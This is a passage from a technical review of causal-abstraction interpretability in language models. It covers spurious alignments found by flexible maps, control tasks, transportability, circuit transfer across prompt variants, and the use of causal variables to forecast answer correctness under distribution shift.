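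The gender result would not mislead anyone, because a model that writes "The woman next to the counter is" already contradicts the hypothesis before any swap. Addition is a more realistic case. Llama-3.1-8B solves over 99% of two-digit additions, and the textbook algorithm uses a carry, which is 1 when the ones digits add up to 10 or more. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, swapping the carry should turn 91 into 81. Rotations alone cannot reliably produce this change in Llama, but the rotation plus linear map could. Without further checks, a researcher might have reported finding the carry in Llama.

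The researchers then trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by a number other than 10. For example, a swap meant to subtract 7 should turn 91 into 84. At least 96.6% of swaps succeeded for every number from 1 to 9. No sensible theory of addition has a carry worth 7, so success with 10 is weak evidence about how Llama adds. The result doesn't show that the carry is absent either, because a map this flexible would presumably also succeed with 7 in a model that did use a carry.

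Two other findings support the view that the variable is spurious. First, removing the two dimensions the map found lowered Llama's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing two random dimensions. If Llama depended on a carry stored there, the drop should have been much larger, although other components might have compensated for the loss. Second, within those two dimensions, the ordinary activations for sums with and without a carry lie next to each other in a region where the answer does not change. A swap pushes them out of it, along a perpendicular direction, into regions that add or subtract 10. For genuine subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural subjects already lie in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

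This evidence is persuasive but not conclusive, partly because a parasite is defined as requiring two "causally independent" directions, a term Sutter, Yao and colleagues define only informally. One condition they consider sufficient is that the directions concern unrelated features of the data. Gender and verb number meet this condition, but a carry and a change of 10 do not, so the argument for addition depends on the geometry and the ablation. They also note that Llama might store a real carry in a nonlinear form.

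Similar errors could affect other methods. If a probe for one property found a direction that also controls an unrelated output, steering along that direction would make the property look like the cause of that output. Sutter, Yao and colleagues raise this possibility but don't test it. They also suggest that a sparse autoencoder might merge two unrelated directions into one feature.

### Smaller maps, new inputs and control tasks

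The simplest remedy is to use the least flexible map that works and to report how the score changes as the map becomes more flexible. However, there is no agreed way to weigh accuracy against flexibility. Researchers who used probes faced the same question, because a complex probe can learn a property that the network never extracts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues say that the probing researchers never settled it.

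Testing on unseen inputs is good at detecting a map that has memorized its training data, as the test with new names showed, but much worse at detecting parasite features, which use real regularities. In the sentiment experiment, Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a map to link entertainment with positive reviews and food with negative ones. Swapping "concert" into "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" should then make the model more likely to call the review positive, regardless of the adjectives. The test sentences used nouns and adjectives absent from training, such as "banquet" and "splendid", and the swaps still had the 37-fold effect shown in the table. The direction that separates food from entertainment also works for new nouns, so a parasite feature built on it does too.

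The sentiment map did fail on swaps that replace a variable with the same value. These swaps should change nothing, but swapping two food nouns, or two entertainment nouns, typically changed the relative probability of "positive" and "negative" by a factor of about four. This is another reason to score same-value swaps separately from swaps that change the value.

Control tasks, which also come from research on probes, measure how much a method can fit regardless of what the network does. The researcher trains the same kind of map on a relation that the network has no reason to use and compares the two scores. The carry worth 7 is in effect a control task, and it removes nearly all the support for the carry worth 10. According to Sutter, Minder and colleagues, researchers have already applied such controls to causal abstraction on the CausalGym benchmark. This is probably the most useful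 of these checks, because it requires no theory of how networks store information and it caught a parasite that had passed on held-out sums. But the researcher has to choose a control that is as easy to fit as the real hypothesis, because a harder one will make an empty result look meaningful.

### When a change of coordinates keeps a variable's meaning

Identifiability theory offers a more principled restriction. It describes how far data and assumptions determine a representation, and which changes they still allow. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) start from a network whose coordinates fall into blocks, one for each high-level variable, and assume this alignment is correct. They then ask which changes of coordinates are guaranteed to preserve every alignment built on those blocks.

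They prove that a change of coordinates has this guarantee only if it transforms values separately within each block and then, at most, moves coordinates to new positions. The transformation within a block can be arbitrarily nonlinear. A change that mixes blocks will break at least one alignment, though it may leave a given alignment intact.

If g and s are the true blocks, the linear map in the gender example is outside the permitted class because it mixes them, replacing g and s with g and s − g. Setting g to 1 in the original coordinates leaves s unchanged. Making the same change in the new coordinates also requires changing s − g by an amount that depends on the current value of g, so a plain swap in the new coordinates is a different operation from one in the old coordinates. By this standard, whether a map mixes variables that are separate in the network matters more than whether it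 is linear.

However, a researcher can apply the standard only if they already know the blocks, which in a language model are what the search is supposed to find. The theorem also covers only exact alignments. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger tested the idea on small autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct their input, trained on artificial data with two known blocks. They trained ten networks besides a reference network and kept the four that reconstructed the data well enough. Edits designed for the reference network also worked in those four, with an error of at most 1.2% of the data's variance. Independently trained networks can therefore share blocks, which suggests a possible check for parasites, but the researchers did not test whether a spurious alignment would fail to transfer.

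### Which translations should count?

Philosophers have long debated a version of this problem. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) pointed out that if any mapping from physical states to a program's states is allowed, the claim that a system runs a program becomes trivial. David Chalmers answered that the system's parts must also have the same causal relations as the program's parts. Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the theorem about unrestricted maps as a stronger triviality argument because its alignments also meet that causal requirement.

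A circuit for the hierarchical equality task illustrates the difficulty. The circuit computes left equality, computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and never computes right equality. But right equality is True exactly when left equality and the answer have the same value, so a researcher can calculate right equality from those two values. Describing the circuit in terms of left and right equality turns it into the standard algorithm, and every intervention on the algorithm corresponds to some operation on the circuit. That operation can be strange. For example, to set left equality while leaving right equality alone, the researcher has to fix one of the circuit's variables and replace the function that computes another.

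Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that the circuit implements the algorithm, relative to a class of translations that includes this one. They accept even unrestricted translations as a minimal definition of implementation, because a researcher can use the resulting map to control the system, but they deny that every true claim of this kind explains the system's behavior. They also think the gerrymandered maps in the theorem are hard to find in practice, and write that reversible neural networks could not learn them. In Sutter, Minder and colleagues' experiments, however, reversible networks failed to learn the map only for the algorithm that stores the first object, and readily learned the maps for the other algorithms.

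They restrict translations because people usually want to predict what a system will do on other inputs, or after more training, and not just explain the small sample of behavior they have observed. Suppose a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces by judging whether the items in each pair are the same and then comparing the judgments. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the same algorithm predicts success with arrows. The prediction holds only if the child's own processing of arrows feeds into the same internal judgment of sameness. An alignment that relies on a translation the system does not itself perform gives no reason to expect this.

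This argument gives a purpose for restricting the maps but doesn't specify which ones to allow. Geiger, Harding and Icard think it partly supports linear maps, because later parts of a network can easily use information stored linearly, but they expect the right class to differ between systems and tasks. They also cite a common set of criteria under which a state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. The gender neuron carries information that the model doesn't use, even though a swap can make the neuron appear to control the verb. A forecaster who relied on the neuron would expect "are" after "The woman next to the counter", but the model would write "is".

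## Should a causal finding on one set of inputs hold on another?

Researchers run interchange tests on particular inputs, so Sutter and colleagues call the relation that distributed alignment search (DAS) tests "input-restricted". Forecasting behavior on other inputs requires a reason to expect the alignment to hold there too. The usual reason comes from statistics, where a causal mechanism can stay the same even when a change in how the data are sampled alters the correlations.

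### Why a mechanism can outlast a correlation

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, gave this idea a precise form. Suppose Y is the quantity to predict, and the data come from several environments, such as different hospitals or experiments. If S is the complete set of Y's direct causes, then

Y = g(X_S, ε)

Here X_S denotes the values of those causes, and ε is noise independent of them. The function g and the distribution of ε are the same in every environment, however the causes vary, as long as nothing intervenes on Y itself.

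For example, suppose X causes Y and Y causes Z, with Y = X + noise and Z = Y + noise. Both noise terms initially have a variance of 1. The table gives the slope of the best straight-line prediction of Y.

| Environment | Predicting Y from X, its cause | Predicting Y from Z, its effect |
|---|---|---|
| X has a variance of 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| X has a variance of 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| X has a variance of 1, and the noise in Z has a variance of 8 | 1 | 0.20 |

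A predictor fitted to Z in one environment is wrong in the other two, although no mechanism changed between the first two.

The word "complete" matters because omitting a cause can make the fitted relationship change on new data. Suppose Y = X₁ + X₂, and X₂ happens to equal X₁ throughout the old data. The slope of Y on X₁ alone is then 2, but it falls to 1 on new data where the two vary independently, even though X₁ causes Y in both datasets. Indirect causes are similarly unreliable because a step between them and Y can change.

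Peters and colleagues also use the argument in reverse, to find causes. They test which sets of variables predict Y in the same way in every environment, and keep only the variables that belong to every set that passes. In a gene experiment, one gene's activity varied more after researchers had disabled other genes, but the difference was no longer significant after accounting for a second gene's activity. The method needs environments that differ, because if they are all alike, sets that contain effects of Y can also pass.

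### What has to stay the same

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim study when an experimental result from one population applies to another, a property they call transportability. In an example from Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect in each age group, and someone wants to know its effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the answer is

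P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z), summed over age groups z

P refers to Los Angeles, P* to New York, and do(x) means that the researcher sets the treatment. Suppose the treatment cures 80% of younger patients and 40% of older ones. The cure rate would then be 70% in a city where three-quarters of patients are young and 50% in a city where one-quarter are.

Suppose the trial recorded language skills instead of age, and skills are related to age but do not affect the treatment or the outcome. The Los Angeles result applies unchanged if New Yorkers differ in skills only because they learn the language earlier, but it needs adjusting if they differ because they are older. The recorded data can be identical in both cases, so we cannot tell from statistics alone which calculation is right.

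A researcher therefore has to know which mechanisms differ. Pearl and Bareinboim record this in a selection diagram, a causal diagram with a marker pointing to each variable whose mechanism may differ between the populations. Leaving out a marker means assuming that the mechanism is the same. If every variable has a marker, the trial is no help in the new population.

Reweighting controlled direct effects to estimate the average natural direct effect on new prompts is a transport calculation of this kind. It assumes that the rest of the prompt does not change the controlled effects.

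### How causal predictors do in practice

The argument has a mixed record in ordinary prediction. *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested it on 16 tasks with tabular data, comparing models trained only on features that causally influence the target with models trained on all the features. The models with all the features were more accurate in every case, both in the original domain and in the new one. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy when moved to the new domain.

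*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that the test did not meet the argument's conditions. The relation between several causal features and the target had changed between domains, while some non-causal features had stayed stable and so gave the larger models useful extra information. This is a fair defense of the theory, but it is of limited help in applying it, because researchers often cannot check in advance whether a mechanism will stay the same.

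A predictor can also be stable but weak. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) give the example of a skin cancer model that uses only the causes of the disease. It ignores symptoms, even if one is highly informative and means the same thing in both groups of patients. For linear regression with a few labeled examples from the new group, they prove that causal knowledge helps when the candidate predictors' errors on that group differ enough. If the differences are too small for the number of examples, no algorithm can reliably exploit them. Large shifts tend to produce large differences, so causal knowledge is most useful when the new group differs greatly from the old one.

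Inside a network, too, a variable might keep its causal role when the inputs shift and still predict the model's behavior less accurately than a probe that reads the whole activation.

### Fixed weights, changing roles

A neural network's weights are the same for every input, so the residual stream after a given layer, taken at all token positions, determines the output by the same function whatever the prompt. The invariance argument therefore applies to the full stream, which holds about 410,000 numbers for a 100-token prompt with 4,096 numbers per token. An alignment covers only a small part of the stream, and the rest is an omitted cause, like X₂ in the example above. A new kind of prompt can change the rest of the stream and so change how the aligned part affects the output.

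Suppose a network should say "yes" if an item costs more than 4 dollars. On every prompt tested so far, a unit h is 1 if the price is above 4 and 0 otherwise, and the network says "yes" exactly when h is 1. Every swap of h succeeds. The table shows three changes to the prompts that would each break the alignment in a different way.

| Change to the prompt | Price | h | Network's answer | Correct answer | Answer if h is flipped |
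|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal comma | 3,50 | 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Mentions a sale | 3.00 | 0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Say no if it costs more than 4, otherwise yes" | 6.00 | 0 | No | No | Yes |

The decimal comma makes the network interpret 3,50 as 350, so it gives h the wrong value. The answer still depends on h, so someone who reads h can predict the mistaken "yes".

On the sale prompt, h is correct but no longer determines the answer. A second unit, g, turns on when a prompt mentions a sale, and the network outputs "yes" if either unit is on. None of the old prompts mentioned a sale, so g was always 0.

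The reversed instruction shows that h stood for "the answer is yes" all along, not "the price is above 4". The two always agreed on the old prompts. The network handles the new prompt correctly, but a researcher who reads h as a price check would conclude that the network had misjudged the price.

An interchange test on the old prompts could not have detected the decimal comma problem, because none of those prompts contained a decimal comma. It would have detected the sale problem only if some of them had mentioned a sale, since swaps that should change the answer to "no" would then have failed. It could have detected the mistaken meaning of h only if, on some old prompt, one of "the price is above 4" and "the answer is yes" had been true and the other false. In the Alpaca price task, for example, a price can pass the lower check and still be too high, so a test can distinguish the lower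 check from the answer.

Repeating the test on new prompts exposes failures only when a swap pairs an old prompt with a reversed-instruction one. For example, if the source is an old prompt with a price of 6 and the base is a reversed one with a price of 3, h is 1 in both, so the swap leaves the answer at "yes" when it should become "no". Swaps between two reversed prompts all succeed, because the price check determines the answer there too. The researcher also has to keep the old alignment frozen, because training a new one on the new prompts would show only that some alignment fits them.

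### Alignments tested on changed prompts

Wu and colleagues froze their rotations in this way for the Alpaca price task. The highest interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) across the layers and tokens they tested fell by at most 0.03 when they changed the bounds, added irrelevant text or changed the answer words.

The highest score across locations can stay high even if the score falls at one of them. IIA dropped in the top layers at the last token when the answer words changed. The correlation between the old and new scores across locations was 0.87, and it rose to 0.92 when the researchers left out the top three layers at that token. They infer that the model merges its result with the answer word late in the computation. So near the output, the aligned subspace seems to have carried something closer to "say yes" than to the price checks, much like h in the toy network.

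A score can drop sharply between datasets because they test different mechanisms, rather than because a finding failed to transfer. In Gemma-2-9B, Trinley and colleagues found that the frozen rotation for repeating the most recent pronoun scored 0.99 on the dataset meant to isolate that mechanism, but 0.12 and 0.00 on the datasets for the other two mechanisms. They were checking whether each rotation was specific to one mechanism, and a specific rotation need not score well on all three datasets. A test of transfer has to change the prompts while keeping the hypothesis and its predictions the same.

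Transfer also depends on the type of map, since the flexible maps that aligned untrained Pythia models did badly on new names. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives some evidence that alignments transfer less well when their swaps push activations further from natural ones.

### When a longer list changes the mechanism

The clearest real case of a model producing an output by a different mechanism comes from a task where it must remember which things go together. A typical prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" Earlier studies, mostly of lists with two or three pairs, had found that models store the position of the relevant pair, here the fourth, and look up the answer there.

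Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this account on lists of 20. They built pairs of prompts for which rival accounts predict different answers. In a short version, the source is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They patched the last token's residual stream from the source into the base. There are four possible results:

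- "Jam", if the patch carries a position, because Ann is second in the source and jam is second in the base.
- "Ale", if it carries the name Ann, because Ann loves ale in the base.
- "Pie", if it carries a pointer to the source's answer.
- "Tea", if it carries nothing that the model uses to find the answer.

In Gemma-2-2b, position controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behavior in the middle. There the position signal was less precise, often leading to an item near the right one, and the model relied more on the name and the pointer.

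Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote a formula that combines the three signals, with weights that depend on where the items are in the list. Its predicted probabilities scored 0.95 for similarity to the patched model's, where 1 means identical. The account based on position alone, which was well supported on short lists, scored 0.44 on long ones, worse than giving every item the same probability (0.50).

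The combined account was more robust. It still held when filler sentences between the pairs made the text ten times longer, but with more filler, the influence of the name weakened. At 10,000 tokens of filler, the position signal had almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first pair.

### Circuits that transfer in one direction

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) is a more systematic search for this kind of change. The researchers wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, the subject matter or the complexity but not the rule for the right answer. In three models, they found a circuit for each variant, then tested it on other variants of the same task. They scored each circuit on faithfulness, measured here as the share of the model's preference for the right answer that the circuit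 preserves.

A transfer counted as failed if the borrowed circuit did worse than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. One circuit in Qwen2.5-7B had a faithfulness of 0.93 on prompts that ask about the first item in a list, but only 0.27 on prompts that ask about the eighth.

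Transfer can be one-way even when the model uses related mechanisms, because the circuit for a harder variant may contain everything needed for the easier one, plus extra parts. These tests concern which components matter, not what they represent, so they are only indirect evidence about alignments.

Testing on a broader mix of inputs can hide differences in mechanism, so a good average over varied prompts is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Rai and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the list task, and a circuit for the list task scored 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found on an equal mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the lists. Almost all of its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits, so the search had joined two mechanisms together.

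### A carry that the search never found

A low score on new problems can also mean that there was nothing to transfer. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Niall Dalton looked for the carry in two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, one after supervised fine-tuning and one after its full training. On 100 addition problems with two or four digits, they answered 99% and 98% correctly, respectively, without writing out any reasoning.

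The study trained Boundless DAS on pairs of four-digit addition problems that differ in the carry entering one column. For example, the base might be 1234 + 1152 = 2386, where no carry enters the tens column, and the source 4129 + 3347 = 7476, where one does. Replacing the base's carry with the source's should change only the tens digit of the base's answer, giving 2396. The study used 1,024 pairs for training, 256 for choosing among the learned alignments, and 64 held-out pairs for the final test.

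| | After supervised fine-tuning | After full training |
|---|---|---|
| IIA on the tuning pairs | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| IIA on the held-out pairs | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Held-out pairs in which all other digits stayed the same | 62.5% | 90.3% |

The held-out scores were one and eight successes out of 64. The scores on the tuning pairs were just as poor, so the search never found a usable carry, and the held-out scores are not evidence that a working alignment failed to generalize. The held-out problems were also of the same kind as the others, so this was not a test under distribution shift.

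Other methods did no better. Linear probes read the incoming carry at the end of the prompt with 71–74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value, but moving activations along the probe's direction did not make the predicted answer more likely. Replacing the full activations of eight tokens just before the column's calculation did not produce the predicted answer on any of 64 problems. The models may spread the carry over more tokens or layers, store it nonlinearly, or add without computing a carry. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations or rule out that the carry is stored somewhere the search did not cover.

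### Saying what a finding covers

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* proposes that researchers make the scope of a causal claim explicit. They should state the estimand (the exact quantity they want to know), the class of interventions the claim is about, and the equivalence class (all the explanations their evidence cannot tell apart).

For the toy network, the estimand might be the share of swaps of h, on prompts with the original instruction, that give the predicted answer. The interventions would be swaps using values from other prompts with that instruction. The equivalence class would contain both "the price is above 4" and "the answer is yes". Writing this down would have suggested the missing experiment of reversing the instruction, which is the simplest way to separate the two.

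Many papers leave the scope of their claims unclear. A pilot survey of 186 claims in 50 publications found that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. Generalizing from results on a single distribution of inputs was a common pattern. The count depends on how the annotators translated verbs such as "encodes" into causal claims, and some researchers may have meant those verbs more loosely. In a separate audit, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, found that none of the ten papers they selected had a section on identification assumptions. A further check of 30 papers gave a similar result. They want authors to list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

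Some researchers prefer a more pragmatic standard and trust a method if it does well on test tasks that resemble its intended use. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* argues that such success is informative only if it rules out explanations that would work on the test task but fail in real use. The pragmatic standard can still be enough when researchers can sample the new inputs, because they can check whether the frozen alignment holds on them. It helps less with inputs that nobody has collected yet.

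The paper suggests using transportability for those cases, and leaves open whether researchers could use its criteria to predict, before editing a model, which prompts the edit will carry over to. They would need something like a selection diagram for the network, which marks the variables whose role may change. Researchers cannot read one directly from the weights, so they would have to build it from experiments that vary one feature of the prompt at a time, such as the length of a list or the wording of an instruction.

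## Do causally validated measures predict behavior under distribution shift better than probes?

Huang and colleagues tested this question most directly. They took high-level models that earlier studies had verified, located those models' variables in Llama-3-8B-Instruct with distributed alignment search (DAS), and used the variables to forecast whether Llama's answers would be correct. They compared these forecasts with those from ordinary probes and from Llama's confidence.

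### Five tasks and ten changes

Huang and colleagues changed the prompts for each task in two ways that should not affect how a model solves it.

| Task | What the model has to do | Variable | Changes to the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Give the name that is not repeated | Order of the names | Names of Chinese poets; new wording |
| Price range | Judge whether a price is between two bounds | The two boundary checks | Prices in £; typos |
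| RAVEL, a dataset about cities | Give a city's country | Country | Labels in Japanese; new example cities |
| MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects | Answer a multiple-choice question | Position of the chosen option | "Alfa, Bravo" for "A, B"; an extra option, "The correct answer is A" |
| UnlearnHP | Pretend not to know Harry Potter when asked which book a passage is from | Refusal | Longer passages; new wording |

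The changes to the prompts lowered the model's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points. Every test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and Huang and colleagues repeated each experiment on three random splits of the data. They chose the layer and other settings for every method using only prompts of the original kind. They dropped answers they could not classify as right or wrong, which were under 10% of the total.

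### Counterfactual simulation

The best method overall, counterfactual simulation, uses interchange interventions to make the forecast itself. It assumes that a model that is still solving the task in its usual way will compute a variable that works in other prompts too. The method has six steps:

1. Collect prompts of the original kind that the model answers correctly. These are the verified prompts.
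2. Train DAS on pairs of verified prompts to find the variable's subspace.
3. Run the model on the new prompt, and record its answer and its activation in that subspace.
4. Run the model on several verified prompts, each time replacing the activation in the subspace with the one from the new prompt.
5. Use the high-level model to work out what answer each patched run should give.
6. Count how often the patched runs give the expected answer. With k verified prompts,

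score = (patched runs that give the expected answer) / k

A higher score means the new answer is more likely to be right. A second version of the method averages the probability of the expected words instead of counting matches. Using several verified prompts matters because the rest of each prompt also affects the output, and averaging over many prompts estimates the variable's own effect.

Suppose the new prompt is "Li Bai and Du Fu were working at the school. Du Fu decided to give a book to", and the model correctly answers "Li Bai", the first name. One verified prompt mentions Mary and John and then repeats "Mary", so the model usually answers "John". If the new prompt's order variable means "answer with the first name", transplanting it into the verified prompt's run should change "John" to "Mary". If the model had instead wrongly answered "Du Fu", the second name, while its order variable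 still pointed to the first, the expected answer in the patched run would be "John", but the actual answer would be "Mary". This mismatch lowers the score, which correctly signals an error.

In this example, the expected value of the variable comes from the model's own answer. Huang and colleagues say that it can also come from the input, and the two choices detect different errors. In the toy price network from the previous section, a decimal comma gave the unit h the wrong value, and the answer followed h. A check against the answer would miss this error because h and the answer agree, but a check against the true price would catch it. On the prompt that mentioned a sale, h was right but another unit overrode it, so only the check against the answer would catch the error. Checking against the input has a practical drawback, because a researcher who can work out the right value of the variable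 can often work out the right answer too, and then doesn't need a forecast.

### Value probing and the other methods

Counterfactual simulation is slow because it needs a separate run for every verified prompt. Value probing avoids this. The researcher trains a linear classifier on verified prompts to read the variable's value from the subspace, then uses the classifier's confidence on the new prompt as the score. If the classifier gives a 97% probability that the order variable means "first", the researcher predicts that the model's answer is probably right. At 55%, the activation is near the boundary between the two values, so the answer is less likely to be right.

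Huang and colleagues hoped that confidence would also be low for activations outside the usual range. But a binary linear classifier can be highly confident about such activations, because its confidence keeps rising as an activation moves away from the decision boundary.

Huang and colleagues compared simulation and value probing with two older methods, confidence scores and correctness probes. Confidence scores use the probability that the model assigns to its own words. The paper tested four versions, using either the first few words or only the words that contain the answer, at two temperatures. Temperature controls how evenly the model spreads its probability. Correctness probes are linear probes trained to separate the activations behind right answers from those behind wrong ones, usually at the last token of the prompt. Unlike simulation and value probing, they need examples of wrong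 answers, which can be scarce when a model rarely fails.

### The scores

These are the AUC-ROC scores for eight of the ten changes. The confidence column shows the best score among the four versions for each change.

| Task and change | Confidence | Last-token probe | Value probing | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, prices in £ | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Indirect object, poets' names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
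| RAVEL, labels in Japanese | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| RAVEL, new example cities | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, new option labels | 0.761 | 0.784 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
| MMLU, misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| UnlearnHP, new wording | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Simulation did best on eight of the ten changes, including the two not shown. It scored slightly below the last-token probe on MMLU with new option labels, and further below confidence on UnlearnHP with longer passages. Its lead on the reworded UnlearnHP prompts is smaller than the standard deviation of its score across splits (0.056).

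Averages over the five original sets of prompts and the ten changed ones show how much each method lost when the prompts changed:

| Method | Original prompts | Changed prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the first words | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Last-token probe | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Probe at the variable's location | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Value probing | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Simulation | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.04 |

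The last-token probe was almost as good as simulation on the original prompts, so a researcher who tested only on those would have had little reason to prefer simulation, which is slower. On the changed prompts, the probe did slightly worse than plain confidence.

### The right place or the right method?

Unlike the last-token probe, simulation reads the model where DAS found the variable and uses an intervention instead of a trained predictor of correctness. To separate the effects of these two differences, Huang and colleagues also trained the ordinary correctness probe at the variable's location.

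In the indirect object task, that location is the second occurrence of the repeated name, in layers 9 to 12. When the prompts used poets' names, moving the probe there raised its score from 0.607 to 0.806. On the price, indirect object and RAVEL tasks, where the variable is not at the last token, moving the probe raised the average score on changed prompts from 0.70 to 0.81. On MMLU and UnlearnHP, where the variable is at the last token, the two probes' scores were nearly identical.

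So a good part of the benefit comes from knowing the causal variable's location, which a researcher can use without running interventions at forecasting time. But a probe at that location doesn't always predict best. On the reworded indirect object prompts, it scored 0.665, while a probe on details left out of the high-level model scored 0.749. The method matters too. With poets' names, simulation scored 0.997, while the probe at the same location scored 0.806.

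### How much of the lead survives a closer look?

Huang and colleagues conclude that causal features are the most robust predictors of correctness. They report that simulation improves on earlier baselines by an average of 13.84%. This figure seems to be the difference in AUC-ROC between simulation and one baseline, confidence in the first words, because simulation averages 0.862 and that baseline averages 0.723.

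Simulation's average lead shrinks to about 0.06 when it is compared with the best non-causal method for each change, picked with hindsight. The lead is about 0.14 on the indirect object and price tasks, but less than 0.02 across RAVEL, MMLU and UnlearnHP. Huang and colleagues also observe that simulation does best on tasks with a fully known algorithm. A forecast is least useful on these tasks, since a short program could compute the right answer and check the model directly.

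Simulation's lead also depends on knowing how to extract the answer from the text and check whether it matches, as the version behind the higher scores in the table does. The version that uses word probabilities scored only 0.624 on prices in £ and 0.655 on the reworded UnlearnHP prompts, below confidence in both cases.

Huang and colleagues respond to the worry that the method needs a known algorithm by arguing that a partial one can be enough. Nobody has a single algorithm for both law and abstract algebra, but every MMLU question requires the model to choose an option and output its label, and their high-level model describes only that step. They also suggest that automated tools could propose variables, and that benchmark designers could use the forecasts to decide which items people should check first. The MMLU results support this argument only weakly, since simulation scored 0.04 higher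 in one comparison and 0.02 lower in the other.

Many of the changes were mild. Longer UnlearnHP passages, for example, lowered accuracy only from 97% to 96%. But one extra experiment varied the size of the change. The original RAVEL prompts show the model one example city before the one it has to place. Huang and colleagues instead showed it two from the same country, and tried this with seven countries. With Vietnamese cities, accuracy was 89%, and simulation (0.932) did about as well as the best confidence score (0.933). With cities in Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the best confidence score fell to 0.739, while simulation stayed at 0.931. This is some of the strongest evidence in the study, because simulation's advantage appeared as the model's performance got worse, when a warning is most useful.

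All ten changes involved the same model. Huang and colleagues tried simulation on two others, but only on RAVEL prompts of the original kind. Simulation scored 0.877 on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 0.649 for the best confidence score. They did not run it on a 70-billion-parameter model because of the cost. The three repeated splits show how much the scores vary with the sample of prompts, but not how much they would vary across models or kinds of change.

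The study also omits a baseline that samples several answers to the same question and measures how well they agree. This method needs no access to activations, so it is an obvious alternative for a developer who can run the model as many times as simulation requires.

Finally, the balanced test sets make the forecasts look more useful than they might be in deployment. Suppose a warning catches 80% of wrong answers and also flags 10% of right ones. In a balanced test set, 89% of the flagged answers are wrong. If only 4% of all answers are wrong, as with the longer UnlearnHP passages, 25% of the flagged answers are wrong, even though the AUC-ROC is the same.

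### A second test, on computer code

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) applied both causal methods to models that judge their own programs. Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b each wrote up to ten programs per problem, then answered "Yes" or "No" to whether each program was correct. Running the programs on test cases showed whether the answers were right. Both models had mediocre accuracy, between 57% and 74% when correct and incorrect programs were weighted equally.

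The high-level model assumed only that the model forms an assessment of the program and that this assessment determines the verdict. The researchers used DAS to look for the assessment in six dimensions of the residual stream at the last token. For simulation, they transplanted each program's assessment into 16 fixed verified prompts and measured how strongly the model's verdict on these prompts shifted toward its verdict on that program.

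The main change was the programming language. The researchers trained each method on programs in Python, C++ or Java and tested it on programs in the other two. These are the average AUC-ROC scores for predicting whether a verdict was right:

| Method | Qwen, same language | Qwen, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
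| Last-token probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |
| Simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |

For Qwen, the pattern matches the earlier result. The probe and the causal methods performed equally well on the original language, but the probe's performance fell three times as much as theirs when the language changed. Value probing beat the better of confidence and the probe by 0.042 on average, with a 95% interval of ±0.021. Simulation had the same average lead, but its interval of ±0.043 includes zero. For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly ahead, possibly because the experiment forced the model to answer at once, whereas it normally reasons first.

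To test whether a six-dimensional subspace transfers better simply because a small probe overfits less, Campos and colleagues also trained probes on random subspaces of the same size, a control the earlier study lacked. In Qwen, these probes scored between 0.48 and 0.61 on new languages, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 for the subspace DAS learned, so the gain came from the learned directions. The intervention added nothing further, since value probing did as well as simulation with a fraction of the compute. In Huang and colleagues' study, by contrast, value probing usually did much worse than simulation.

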